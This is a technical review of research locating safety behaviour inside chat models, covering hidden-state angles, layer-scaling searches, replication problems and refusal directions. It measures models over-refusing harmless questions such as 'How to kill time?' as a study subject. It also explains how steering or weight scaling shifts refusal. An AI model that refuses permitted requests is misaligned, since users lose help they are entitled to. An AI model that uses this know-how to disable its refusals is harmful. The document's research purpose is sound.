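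Most of the information in a hidden state probably lies in its direction, because models such as Llama and Qwen rescale the state to a fixed length before each attention or feed-forward step, so the step receives only the direction. Length still has an indirect effect, since adding the same vector turns a long hidden state less than a short one. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) trained linear probes on the full last-token hidden state, on the same vector scaled to length one, and on its length alone. For the four concepts tested, the information was mainly in the direction.

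Switching from cosine to plain distance is risky because distance can mostly reflect vector length. In the Gemma 3 model with tightly packed vectors, distance and length had a correlation of 0.99. But length can also be informative. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) used the movement of hidden states to predict whether a model's answer was correct. On Qwen3 reasoning models, measures based on distance worked far better than those based on cosine, some of which did worse than guessing. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, cosine was sometimes as good or better. A separate plot of average vector length for each class is easy to make and shows whether the classes differ in length, which cosine ignores.

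### Prompt sets that differ in more than harm

Many studies take harmful prompts from one public dataset and ordinary prompts from another, and differences in wording between the two can strongly affect cosine similarity. In *Latent Undertow* (2026), a single typo rotated the hidden state at the typo's position by 43 to 56 degrees on average, so a large angle doesn't require a large change in meaning.

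In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured how well wording alone separates such lists. They trained linear classifiers on last-token hidden states from seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, and these exceeded 98% accuracy on held-out prompts from the same datasets. But a naive Bayes classifier using only counts of words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100% on the same task, mostly above 95%.

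They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content with something innocent while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The hidden-state classifiers classified only 8–37% of these prompts as harmless. Paraphrasing them to break up the original wording raised the figure to 83–100%. Some of the replacements are odd English, which may have contributed to the errors, but the improvement after paraphrasing strongly suggests that the classifiers were relying on phrasing.

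Depth and safety training made little difference. Classifiers on the first layer already reached 94% to 98%, and those on the pre-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B reached 99.6%. The lists are therefore easy to tell apart even where Li and colleagues saw no angular gap in similar models. A classifier will use any difference that works, so separating two lists of this kind is weak evidence that a model represents harm, though these results don't rule out such a representation.

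Matched pairs of prompts keep differences in sentence template and topic from distorting cosine similarity. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes how to build them. It compares requests that models refuse as unsafe with requests they refuse because they lack the knowledge. The two requests in each pair share a template and a topic, and only the reason for refusing changes. Automatic rules and a language model filter the candidates, and a final check confirms that models respond to them as intended. The same steps would work for pairing harmful prompts with ordinary ones.

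A word-count baseline shows how much the vocabulary still differs between the two sets of prompts. It is a naive Bayes classifier trained on the prompts' word counts and tested on held-out prompts, with both members of each matched pair on the same side of the split. Accuracy near 50% means that individual words do little to distinguish the sets. At 95%, the angular gap could come entirely from vocabulary. The test is worth repeating with prompt length as the only input.

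Another useful control is the gap between two lists of harmless prompts from different sources, such as trivia questions and writing instructions. If this gap is 8 degrees at layer 15, a gap of 10 degrees for harmful prompts is weak evidence of an effect specific to harm.

Shuffling the labels does not control for confounding. It breaks the labels' link to wording as well as their link to harm, so two lists that differ only in style will easily produce a significant result. A restricted shuffle is more useful because it swaps labels only within matched pairs, or only among prompts of similar length. This keeps the matched feature balanced in every shuffled sample, so that feature can no longer produce a significant result.

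The chance level has to come from real hidden states, because formulas for random vectors underestimate how much cosines vary by chance. Cosines between random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a standard deviation of about 0.016. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) compared what neighbouring layers of a Llama model add to the hidden states of unrelated tokens and found a standard deviation of 0.033. This is about twice as large because these contributions vary mostly within 500 to 800 dimensions.

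### A large angle does not make a layer important

Even when the angles are accurate and the prompts well matched, the layer where vectors turn most is not necessarily the layer that matters most. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the amount a layer turns its input indicates its importance. The score it tests is one minus the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output, averaged over all tokens, so a layer that barely turns its input scores close to zero.

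They prove that a layer with a low score can still be essential. For any set of distinct labelled inputs and any positive number ε, however small, there is a transformer that answers every input correctly and has one layer with a score of exactly ε, the lowest in the network. Removing that layer makes every answer wrong. In what they call a snowball effect, the layer makes a tiny change that later layers amplify. Other layers get high scores because they make large changes in dimensions that never influence the answer.

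A theorem about specially built networks is weak evidence about trained ones, so they also removed layers from Mistral, Pythia and OLMo, one at a time, and measured how much accuracy fell on ten datasets. The correlation between score and accuracy loss was moderate in Pythia (0.46 in absolute value) and weak in Mistral (0.23) and OLMo (0.15). In the most striking case, layer 16 of OLMo had a very low score, but removing it cut accuracy by an average of 66%.

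The paper's finding that cosine similarity misjudged a layer's relevance in 93.8% of cases is less damning than it sounds. For each dataset, the paper ranked the 28 middle layers of each model by score and by actual loss, and counted a case as misjudged unless the two ranks matched exactly. A random ranking would miss in 27 of 28 cases, or 96.4%, and a ranking that was off by one place throughout would miss every time. The rate of substantial errors, 53.6%, is more informative, although it depends on the threshold for "substantial".

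Cosine similarity still has some use in choosing which layers to remove. Removing a quarter of Llama-3-8B left an average accuracy of 60.1% across eight benchmarks when layers were chosen by cosine, compared with 65.0% when they were chosen by measured loss and 70.0% for the intact model. Choosing by cosine took about nine minutes, while choosing by measured loss took nearly five hours. But the choice of method can change a scientific conclusion. Gromov and colleagues found that common-sense accuracy fell as soon as they removed any layers. With layers chosen by measured loss, Llama-3-8B kept more than 75% accuracy on the same test after losing 22% of its layers.

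All these figures compare one prompt's vectors before and after a layer, so neither the 93.8% nor the correlations apply to the angular gap between two prompts at the same layer. The snowball argument does apply. Suppose an ordinary and a harmful prompt both have the vector (10, 0), and layer 5 changes the harmful one to (10, 0.1). The angle between them is 0.6 degrees, too small to see on a plot. Layer 9 then multiplies the second entry by 100, giving (10, 10) and an angle of 45 degrees. The curve points to layer 9, but layer 9 only amplified a difference that layer 5 had created. The point about irrelevant dimensions also applies, since a wide gap may lie in dimensions that don't affect whether the model refuses.

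### A checklist

1. At every layer, record the largest entry of the last-token hidden state and the share of variance in the most variable dimension. If that share exceeds about 1%, don't rely on raw cosines alone.
2. Recompute the curves after centring on the midpoint of the two class means, and again after standardising by the within-class spread.
3. Plot average vector length for each class. If the analysis averages over positions, leave out the first.
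4. Report how well word counts, and prompt length alone, separate the two lists.
5. Compute the gap between two harmless lists from different sources as a baseline.
6. Shuffle labels within matched pairs where possible, and otherwise among prompts of similar length.
7. Treat the layers where the gap widens as candidates, and intervene on them before calling them important.

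## From a gap in the curves to a band of layers

Li and colleagues use a second stage to turn the angular gap into an exact band of safety layers. They strengthen or weaken groups of layers and count how many questions the model refuses. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example, the band runs from layer 6 to layer 14, counting from 0. Other researchers who repeated the work found the same gap but could not reproduce the bands.

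### The algorithm

The first range runs from the layer where the gap appears to the layer where it first levels off. Li and colleagues do not stop at this range because cosine similarity loses information by reducing two vectors of thousands of numbers to a single number, and because the averaged curves only approximate how the model treats different pairs of prompts. The full procedure has five steps.

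1. Plot the angular gap and take a first range, from layer i to layer j. A range that is too narrow is acceptable, because later steps can widen it.
2. Give the unmodified model 721 harmless questions that contain a dangerous-sounding verb, such as "How to kill time?", and count the refusals. This count is the baseline.
3. Multiply the weights in layers i to j by a factor near 1, and count again.
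4. Keep the lower end at i and try different upper ends, counting refusals for each range. If the factor is above 1, choose the upper end with the most refusals. If it is below 1, choose the one with the fewest.
5. Keep that upper end and find the lower end in the same way.

The counting needs little compute because the first four to eight tokens of each reply are enough to tell whether these models will refuse. Testing ten ranges on 721 questions takes fewer than 60,000 generated tokens.

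### What the factor does to a layer

Larger weights increase what a layer adds to the hidden state, and later layers respond to the altered state. The effect is stronger than you would expect from the scaling factor, because several weight matrices act one after another within a layer. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) reuse the scaling method in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* to find harmful training data, scaling four matrices in the attention step and three in the feed-forward step.

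Attention's output passes through two of its four matrices, so its size changes with the square of the factor. The other two matrices determine which positions attention reads from, and enlarging them concentrates attention on fewer positions. The feed-forward output depends on three matrices, so it changes roughly with the cube of the factor.

| Factor | Attention output multiplied by | Feed-forward output multiplied by about |
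|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| 1.15 | 1.32 | 1.52 |
| 1.2 | 1.44 | 1.73 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.38 |

These figures hold when the input and attention pattern are fixed and all seven matrices are scaled. A factor of 1.2 is then a substantial intervention, especially across seven consecutive layers.

### Why count refusals of harmless questions?

The obvious way to measure safety is to count how many harmful requests the model answers. Multiplying layers 7 to 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 1.2 reduced the number of answered requests in a standard harmful set from 29 to 9. But scaling layers 6 to 12 also leaves 9, and so few answers remain that the count can't distinguish one range of layers from another.

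The number of over-refusals has much more room to change in either direction, since the unmodified Llama-2 model refuses 169 of the 721 harmless questions. For the same two ranges, the model refused 283 and 371 of them, a difference of 88.

Li and colleagues justify the substitution by arguing that over-refusal is a side effect of safety training and so depends on the same layers. This is plausible, and in the Llama-3 example scaling made the model answer fewer harmful requests. But every question in the set pairs an alarming verb with a harmless meaning, so a layer that only reacts to the word "kill" would increase the count just as a layer that recognises harm would. The count therefore measures how readily the model refuses, and a model that gets worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones can score higher.

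### Choosing the factor

If the factor is too close to 1, moving the ends of the range changes almost nothing. With a factor of 1.05, Llama-3 refused 199, 197, 192 and 194 questions as the upper end moved from layer 12 to layer 15. Llama-2 refused 185, 184, 183 and 187 as it moved from layer 13 to layer 16. The standard deviations of the two sets of counts average only 2.4.

If the factor is too large, the model's replies stop making sense. With layers 7 to 12 multiplied by 1.5, Llama-3 responded to "How to kill time?" with a repetitive passage about trying to make a smile. This is neither a refusal nor an answer, so refusal counts are no longer informative. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, which scales one layer at a time, reports that many layers behave erratically once the change exceeds 20%.

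Li and colleagues start at 1 and move away in steps of 0.05, repeating the search for one end of the band at each value. They stop when the standard deviation of the refusal counts first reaches about 15 to 20, which gave 1.15 for Llama-2. The five counts from its upper-end search have a standard deviation of 18.7, within that range.

The rule ensures that the counts will vary, but not necessarily for a reason connected with safety. Any five different numbers have a maximum, whether or not a band exists. A better test of the factor is whether nearby values give the same band.

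### Llama-2-7B-Chat step by step

For Llama-2, the search for the upper end kept the lower end fixed at layer 9, and the search for the lower end kept the upper end fixed at layer 14. The factor was 1.15 and the baseline was 169.

| Upper-end search | Refusals | Lower-end search | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 | 187 | 8–14 | 263 |
| 9–13 | 227 | 7–14 | 268 |
| **9–14** | **237** | **6–14** | **297** |
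| 9–15 | 218 | 5–14 | 189 |
| 9–16 | 219 | 4–14 | 202 |

Amplifying layers 9 to 12 adds only 18 refusals to the baseline. Including layer 13 adds another 40 and layer 14 another 10, while layer 15 reduces the count by 19. With the upper end fixed at layer 14, extending the range downwards raises the count until it reaches 297 at layer 6. Including layer 5 cuts it to 189, so the final band runs from layer 6 to layer 14.

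The lower end is much better supported than the upper end. The count falls by 108 between layers 6–14 and 5–14, but differs by only 10 questions out of 721 between 9–14 and 9–13. Whether 10 is meaningful depends on how many individual answers changed, which Li and colleagues don't report. If the model refused 25 questions only with 9–14 amplified and 15 only with 9–13, the difference would have a standard error of √40, or about 6.3, and another sample of similar questions could reverse it. Resampling the questions, as with the prompts behind the angular gap, would produce an error band for each end.

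The published search for Llama-2 also reports only ten of the 528 contiguous ranges possible in a 32-layer model. It found layer 14 to be the best upper end when the lower end was at 9, but the table doesn't show whether 14 is still best once the lower end moves to 6. So 6–14 is the best of the reported ranges, which is a weaker claim than that these are the most important layers for safety.

### The other three bands

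The same procedure gave these bands for the four models:

| Model | Layers in model | Factor | Band | Share of layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 32 | 1.15 | 6–14 | 28% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32 | 1.2 | 6–12 | 22% |
| Gemma-2B-it | 18 | 1.1 | 6–11 | 33% |
| Phi-3-mini | 32 | 0.8 | 11–15 | 16% |

Phi-3 provides the best internal check because Li and colleagues searched for the band both by shrinking weights and by enlarging them. Scaling layers 11 to 15 by 0.8 gave the fewest refusals (149), and scaling the same layers by 1.2 gave the most (368), against a baseline of 270. An artefact of enlarging weights would be unlikely to produce the same band when the weights shrink. However, both searches used the same questions, so their agreement doesn't show that the band would hold for other questions.

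The lower end of Gemma's band is very uncertain. The model refused 407 questions with layers 6 to 11 amplified and 404 with layers 5 to 11, so whether layer 5 belongs to the band depends on a difference of only three refusals.

The problem is different for Llama-3, whose counts don't rise steadily to a peak. As the upper end of the band moved from layer 10 to layer 14, the counts were 272, 241, 283, 266 and 256. As the lower end moved from layer 8 to layer 4, they were 334, 283, 371, 358 and 223. Adding layer 11 lowered the count by 31, and adding layer 7 lowered it by 51. By the paper's reasoning, a layer that lowers the count doesn't contribute to safety, yet both layers are inside the published band.

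### Does an irrelevant layer dilute the effect?

Li and colleagues attribute these falls to dilution. They argue that when the range grows to include a layer unrelated to safety, safety-related weights make up a smaller proportion of the amplified weights, so over-refusal weakens. If they are right, a fall in the count marks the edge of the band.

The argument doesn't fit how a model adds up its layers' contributions. The contributions don't have to sum to a fixed total, so amplifying layer 5 leaves the weights of layers 6 to 14 as large as before and doesn't undo their amplification.

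A weaker kind of dilution is possible in models that rescale the hidden state before each step. Suppose the part of a hidden state that favours refusal has length 3, and the rest has length 4 and is at right angles to it. The total length is 5, so the refusal part is 0.60 of the total. If an irrelevant layer increases the rest to 4.5, the total becomes 5.41 and the refusal part's share falls to 0.55. But rescaling also shrinks whatever favours answering by the same proportion, so this need not change which of the two is stronger.

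The Llama-2 counts make dilution an even less likely explanation. Amplifying layers 6 to 14 adds 128 refusals to the baseline. If the effect depended on the proportion of relevant layers, adding an irrelevant layer 5 to these nine would preserve nine-tenths of it, giving a count of about 284. The actual count is 189, so including layer 5 removes 108 of the 128 extra refusals. Layer 5 is therefore relevant to the outcome, and amplifying it must either work against refusal or disrupt what the later layers do.

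Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SLDR*, provide direct evidence by scaling one layer at a time. They increase and decrease its attention and feed-forward weights by 10% and 20%, and count over-refusals each time. If c⁺ is the count after an increase of size α and c⁻ the count after an equal decrease, the layer's score is

κ = the larger of (c⁺ − c⁻) / α for α = 0.1 and α = 0.2

A positive score means that strengthening the layer increases refusal, and a negative score means that it reduces refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a few layers had strongly positive or negative scores, while many were close to zero. The layers near zero are the best candidates for irrelevant ones, but some others clearly reduce refusal when strengthened, so the falls in Li and colleagues' counts can be explained without dilution. The formula may even understate this reduction because it takes the larger of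 the scores at two values of α. A layer that scores −100 at one value and −200 at the other is given −100.

Single-layer scores can't be added up to predict the effect of a range of layers. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* uses almost the same score and finds layer 13 the most sensitive in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where strengthening it sharply increases refusals. Yet in Li and colleagues' search, adding layer 13 to the range 7–12 lowered the refusal count from 283 to 266. The two over-refusal sets may differ, which could explain part of the disagreement. It is also possible that strengthening layer 13 increases refusals only when the earlier layers aren't amplified, since amplifying them changes its input.

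The search in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* began at layer 11, on the assumption that earlier layers are not sensitive to safety. It therefore never tested layers 6 to 10, which make up most of the published band for Llama-3. Its result casts doubt on the band's upper end, layer 12, but provides little evidence about the rest.

### Repeating the search with other data

Li, Su and colleagues proposed a criterion for any claim to have located safety in a model. If a safety region is a real property of the model, different datasets should lead to the same region, even when they contain different kinds of harm. They call this convergent identifiability. It is separate from whether changing the region alters the model's safety and whether doing so leaves other abilities intact.

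They measure agreement by dividing the number of components found in every region by the number found in at least one. If one dataset gave layers 6–12 and another gave 6–14, the two regions would share seven of nine layers, an overlap of 0.78. With ten datasets this measure is strict, because a component doesn't count as shared if it is absent from even one dataset's region. They also applied the measure to three methods that locate safety in individual weights, neurons or the small add-on matrices used in fine-tuning. Most overlaps were between 0.28 and 0.72, and one was only 0.01.

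For the layers, the researchers tested the two stages separately. The gap passed because its three phases stayed in nearly the same place with all ten sets of harmful prompts. However, the researchers compared the plots by eye and did not calculate a starting layer for each set, so they could have missed small shifts.

Li, Su and colleagues ran into a problem at the scaling stage before they changed any data. The code that Li and colleagues had released did not include the part that decides whether a reply is a refusal, so Li, Su and colleagues built two replacements. One searched the replies for stock phrases, using those listed in the original paper and others they found themselves. The other used GPT-4 Turbo to classify the start of each reply as following the instruction, rejecting it or unclear.

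To check both methods, one of the researchers classified replies to 100 of the questions for each model by hand. They used Cohen's kappa to measure how closely each method agreed with the hand classifications, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4's kappa was between 0.88 and 0.98, higher than the phrase search's on every model.

| Model | Phrase search and human | GPT-4 and human |
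|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Gemma | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Phi-3 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Neither method reproduced the published baseline of 169 refusals for Llama-2. Judging error is unlikely to explain this mismatch, because both methods agreed very closely with the human on that model. For Llama-3, the counts in the upper-end search differed in size from the published ones. For Phi-3, the count seemed to reach its minimum at the last layer instead of at layer 15, where it should. The replication reports a set of 731 questions, not 721, but ten extra questions can change a count by at most ten.

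They then repeated the upper-end search with questions from OR-Bench, a public collection of 80,000 prompts, in ten categories, designed to provoke over-refusal. They drew two new sets, each the same size as the original and with equal numbers from each category, and used GPT-4 as the judge. For Llama-2, both new sets gave curves with several peaks. The peaks lay at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29 for Llama-2 and at 13, 16 and 28 for Llama-3, and they did not coincide across datasets. The published upper ends are layer 14 for Llama-2 and layer 12 for Llama-3. On Phi-3, neither new set produced the expected minimum. Even with the original questions, Gemma's curve was too smooth to give a precise upper end.

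Several peaks are to be expected if some layers promote refusal and others oppose it. As a simplified example, suppose that six layers have additive effects on the count of +30, +20, −25, −5, +40 and −10. Extending the range one layer at a time then gives totals of 30, 50, 25, 20, 60 and 50, with a small peak at the second layer and a higher one at the fifth. If another set of questions reduces the fifth layer's effect from +40 to +25, the totals become 30, 50, 25, 20, 45 and 35, and the highest peak moves to the second layer. A moderate change in one layer has moved the end of the band by three layers, although every layer's effect still has the same sign. The position of the highest peak is therefore a fragile measurement, even when the effects of individual layers are fairly stable.

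The replication also has limits. Li, Su and colleagues kept the lower end fixed at the start of the first range and moved only the upper end, so they did not test the sharp drop at layer 5 in Llama-2. They also kept the published factors, although the original procedure chooses a factor based on the counts it produces. A factor tuned for the new questions might have given clearer peaks. These limits could explain some of the disagreement on OR-Bench, but not the failure to reproduce Llama-2's baseline, which involves no scaling.

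### Which stage to rely on

The evidence for the gap is much stronger than the evidence for the exact band. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide related evidence in *RAS*, where they built a score for checking whether modified models still refuse harmful requests. They computed the direction from ordinary to harmful prompts in Llama-3.1-8B with five different prompt configurations. The five directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.939, or an angle of about 20 degrees, whereas unrelated directions would be close to 90 degrees apart. The sets had only 11 prompts of each kind, which makes the agreement more impressive.

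Stable geometry still doesn't determine which layers to select. Huang and colleagues chose their layers by hand, favouring consecutive ones with a large and steady separation, and selected layers 22 to 30 for Llama-3.1-8B. Li and colleagues looked for the layers where the gap widens, and began their search at layer 7 of Llama-3-8B, which has the same number of layers. Even when applied consistently, these two criteria can give ranges that don't overlap.

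The scaling stage shows that changing the weights of these middle layers changes how often the model refuses, which the curves alone could not show. It is weaker at locating the exact ends of the band. In the published searches, it moved the lower end by at most three layers from the starting point: from 9 to 6 in Llama-2, from 8 to 6 in Gemma, from 7 to 6 in Llama-3 and not at all in Phi-3. It therefore adds little when a rough range is enough. To find exact ends, researchers should repeat the search with at least two sets of questions and several factors, and also score each layer separately. Li, Su and colleagues stress that their results don't refute the reported benefits of using such regions, and freezing a roughly correct band during fine-tuning could still help even if its ends are several layers off.

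## What the separation stands for: wording, recognised harm or the decision to refuse

An angular gap shows that a chat model represents harmful and ordinary prompts differently. The difference may reflect the wording of the prompts, the model's recognition that a request is harmful, or its decision to refuse. These usually occur together, since most harmful prompts in test sets contain alarming words and most chat models refuse them.

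Two early papers seem to disagree on when the separation arises. Li and colleagues found no separation in models before safety training and concluded that safety training creates it. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, were able to separate harmful from ordinary prompts in the early layers of similar models. They concluded that models learn the concept of harm in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, and that safety training only links this concept to refusal.

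### Classifiers that work within a few layers

Zhou and colleagues also read the last-token hidden state at every layer, but they trained classifiers on it instead of comparing angles. They used a linear classifier and a neural network with a single layer of 100 units, reasoning that if such weak classifiers succeed, the model must already have separated the prompts. The harmful prompts came from three public test sets, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the ordinary ones. They tested models from five families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, including versions from before and after safety training.

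Accuracy on the embeddings was no better than guessing, as expected when every prompt ends in the same token. It approached 80% after one layer and passed 95% a few layers later. Models without safety training gave about the same accuracy as chat models.

The classifiers could also sort prompts as ordinary, harmful or jailbreak. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the linear classifier was 85% accurate at layer 0 and 98% accurate at layer 2. Li and colleagues started at layer 9 of the same model when they searched for the layer where the angular gap appears.

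### A small offset that angles miss

Both observations can be correct, because an angle depends on all dimensions while a classifier can pick out a single direction. Suppose every hidden state at some layer is the sum of a component of length 10, shared by all prompts, and random noise that differs between prompts. The noise has length 5, spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions. Harmful prompts also have an offset of length 1, at right angles to the shared component.

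In so many dimensions, the noise vectors of two prompts are almost at right angles to each other and to everything else. The squared length is then about 100 + 25 = 125 for an ordinary prompt and 126 for a harmful one. The dot product is about 100 for both kinds of pair, so

ordinary–ordinary: 100 / 125 = 0.800, or 36.9 degrees

ordinary–harmful: 100 / √(125 × 126) = 0.797, or 37.2 degrees

The angular gap is 0.3 degrees, too small to see on a plot. But the noise along the offset has a standard deviation of 5/√4,096 = 0.078, so the two classes lie about 13 standard deviations apart. A threshold halfway between them would misclassify fewer than one prompt in a billion. A direction estimated from 100 prompts of each class would still keep them more than 10 standard deviations apart.

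A longer offset widens the gap but can hardly improve the classifier:

| Length of offset | Angular gap | Distance between classes along the offset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3° | 13 standard deviations |
| 5 | 6.2° | 64 standard deviations |
| 10 | 16.5° | 128 standard deviations |

Safety training could therefore produce a visible gap by enlarging a difference that pretraining had already created. Later layers could likewise enlarge a difference that arose in earlier ones. A model with a flat pair curve may still be able to tell the classes apart, so Li and colleagues' result supports only the conclusion that safety training makes the separation large, which is narrower than the one they drew.

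Zhou and colleagues' plots suggest that real models behave like the example. The plots use t-SNE, which places vectors on a flat map and keeps near neighbours together where possible. t-SNE relies on overall distances, so it should miss a small offset, just as angles do. In most chat models, harmful and ordinary prompts formed clearly separate regions only after eight or nine layers. In models without safety training, the map separated the prompts poorly at every layer, although the classifiers could still tell them apart.

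### What safety training adds

Pre-trained models also refuse some requests. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that they refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, compared with 90% and 3% for chat models. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, chat training strengthened an existing refusal mechanism. LLaMA 1 7B, whose training data predates ChatGPT, was an exception, so newer models may have learned refusal from chatbot replies in their training text. In comparisons of models "before and after safety training", the earlier model may therefore already refuse some requests.

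The developers of the open model OLMo-3 released checkpoints from throughout its training. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, used these to track the directions that distinguish moral from neutral text. The directions formed during pretraining. The first stage of chat training turned them by about 40 degrees, and later stages left them there.

The direction between refused and answered requests changed far more. Its cosine similarity with the corresponding direction in the pre-trained model was 0.155, an angle of 81 degrees. This is above the 0.07 that comparable random directions rarely exceed, but training after pretraining built most of the refusal direction. The result is consistent with both papers if Zhou's classifiers picked up content learned in pretraining and Li's gap mostly reflects the newer refusal direction. But it comes from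 one model, and the findings on Qwen and Gemma suggest that other models reuse more of what they learned in pretraining.

### Harm or wording?

Zhou and colleagues' classifiers may have separated harmful from ordinary prompts largely by source rather than by harm, since the two sets came from different sources. In a control experiment, the researchers trained the same classifiers to tell GPT-4's harmless prompts from Claude's. Accuracy averaged about 94–97% across layers, even though the topics were similar and human readers found the two sets hard to distinguish. Claude's prompts were longer, at 13.9 tokens against 9.8, which may partly explain this accuracy.

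Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on Llama-3.1-70B's hidden states to distinguish ordinary instructions from ForbiddenQuestions prompts. It scored 99.4% on held-out prompts from those sources but flagged only 0.4% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench. One plausible reason is that the classifier had learned to separate questions from instructions, and AdvBench consists mostly of instructions.

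However, wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) used harmful and harmless prompts matched on surface features. Each probe's score was the probability that it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. A probe restricted to surface features scored 0.54, while one on the internal state of Falcon-Mamba-7B, a model without attention, scored 0.95. Probes on five pretrained Mamba models scored between 0.89 and 0.99, so pretraining seems to be enough for at least some recognition of harm.

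Results from several languages are also evidence against vocabulary as the explanation for the separation. In the multilingual model studied in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), harm directions found separately in English and in Indian languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 at layer 11. The prompts would share few words across languages, though they could still share topics and sentence patterns.

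Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, varied harm and alarming words separately, with 120 prompts in each group. The harm score came from a linear probe on the last-token hidden state of Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Prompts | Refused | Mean harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with alarming words | 100% | 0.983 |
| Harmful, without alarming words | 100% | 0.982 |
| Harmless, with alarming words | 59% | 0.225 |
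| Harmless, without alarming words | 8% | 0.035 |

Both groups of harmful prompts came from AdvBench and differed only in whether they contained alarming words. The refusal rate and the score were the same with and without these words. Because the refusal rate was already 100%, alarming words could not have raised it, so Kwon repeated the test on SmolLM2, which refuses less often. It refused 66% of the prompts with alarming words and 59% of those without. Alarming words thus seem to have a small effect on whether these models refuse harmful requests and a larger effect on over-refusal. The probe still depended on phrasing, since harmful prompts from another test set scored only 0.49 on average.

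### From the middle layers to the first word

Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens to find out what happens after the early layers. It applies the model's final scoring step to a hidden state from an earlier layer, which shows the tokens the model would favour if it stopped there. The tokens were meaningless in the first layers. From about layer 16 to layer 24 of Llama-2-7B-Chat, ordinary prompts produced positive tokens such as "glad" and "sure", while harmful prompts produced negative tokens such as "sorry" and "cannot". The last layers turned these into the opening of the reply. Models without safety training did not show this pattern.

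Zhou and colleagues call the tokens emotional, but words such as "sorry" and "cannot" are also how refusals begin. The logit lens only converts a hidden state into scores for possible next words, so it works well for finding a developing refusal but can easily miss a judgement about harm that hasn't yet affected the answer.

They also measured how consistent these tokens were across prompts. For each harmful prompt, they listed the five highest-scoring tokens at a layer, then found the five tokens that appeared in the most lists. The consistency score is the share of lists that contain each of those five tokens, averaged over the five. Across seven chat models, those with higher scores tended to give fewer harmful answers, with a correlation of −0.52 for plain harmful prompts and −0.81 for jailbreak prompts. With only seven models, a correlation of −0.52 could easily arise by chance. The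 −0.81 correlation is more convincing, although several of the models are closely related.

### Harmfulness and refusal at two positions

Zhao and colleagues separated recognised harm from refusal by looking at harmful requests that models answer and harmless ones that they refuse. The hidden state of an answered harmful request should resemble those of other harmful requests if hidden states group by harm, and those of other answered requests if they group by refusal.

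The experiment used three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and two positions, the last token of the request and the last token of the template. At every layer, Zhao and colleagues averaged the hidden states of refused harmful prompts and of answered harmless prompts. They then scored the unusual cases with

s(h) = cos(h, mean of refused harmful) − cos(h, mean of answered harmless)

A positive score means that a hidden state is closer to the refused harmful prompts. The results at the two positions were opposite:

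| Prompts tested | Last token of the request | Last token of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Closer to refused harmful | Closer to answered harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Closer to answered harmless | Closer to refused harmful |

The hidden states grouped mainly by harm at the end of the request and mainly by refusal at the end of the template. The grouping by refusal appeared in early layers of Llama-3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers of Llama-2. In a comparison with neighbouring positions, the hidden states for both unusual cases grouped by harm in all three models only at the last token of the request.

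The choice of prompts weakens this comparison. Zhao and colleagues collected answered harmful prompts separately for each position. With the full template, the models refused almost everything in AdvBench, so many of the answered prompts had to come from another dataset. Without the template's ending, the models answered more AdvBench prompts. The answered harmful prompts may therefore have resembled the refused ones at the end of the request partly because both came from AdvBench.

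Steering provides evidence that doesn't depend on grouping. It means adding a direction to the hidden states while the model runs and observing how the answer changes. Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the template. Adding the harmfulness direction made Llama-3 refuse up to 94% of harmless prompts, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

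Both directions can cause refusal, so the reply-inversion experiment uses a prompt intended to make their effects differ. Each request is followed by a question about whether it could cause harm, with instructions to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A model that judges a harmless request to be harmful should say "Certainly", while pushing it towards refusal should make "No" more likely. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed many answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left them at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not.

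This is the best evidence that the two directions have different functions, but it doesn't separate the effect of direction from that of token position. Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question. They added the refusal direction to all tokens, including the template's, because adding it to the request alone had almost no effect. Later results on the harmfulness direction are mixed. Reblitz-Richardson reports that it reversed 33% of answers in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the figure was initially 23% but fell to zero in a stricter test that compared the harmfulness direction with random directions of equal length.

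The two directions also had a low cosine similarity, about 0.1 in Llama-2, but this is weaker evidence that they represent different things. They come from different token positions, where hidden states can vary along different dimensions even if they represent the same thing. Kwon withdrew a similar claim that was based on a cosine of about 0.1 between a harm direction and a refusal direction. Kwon's prompts included many over-refusals triggered by alarming words, so the refusal direction partly reflected those words.

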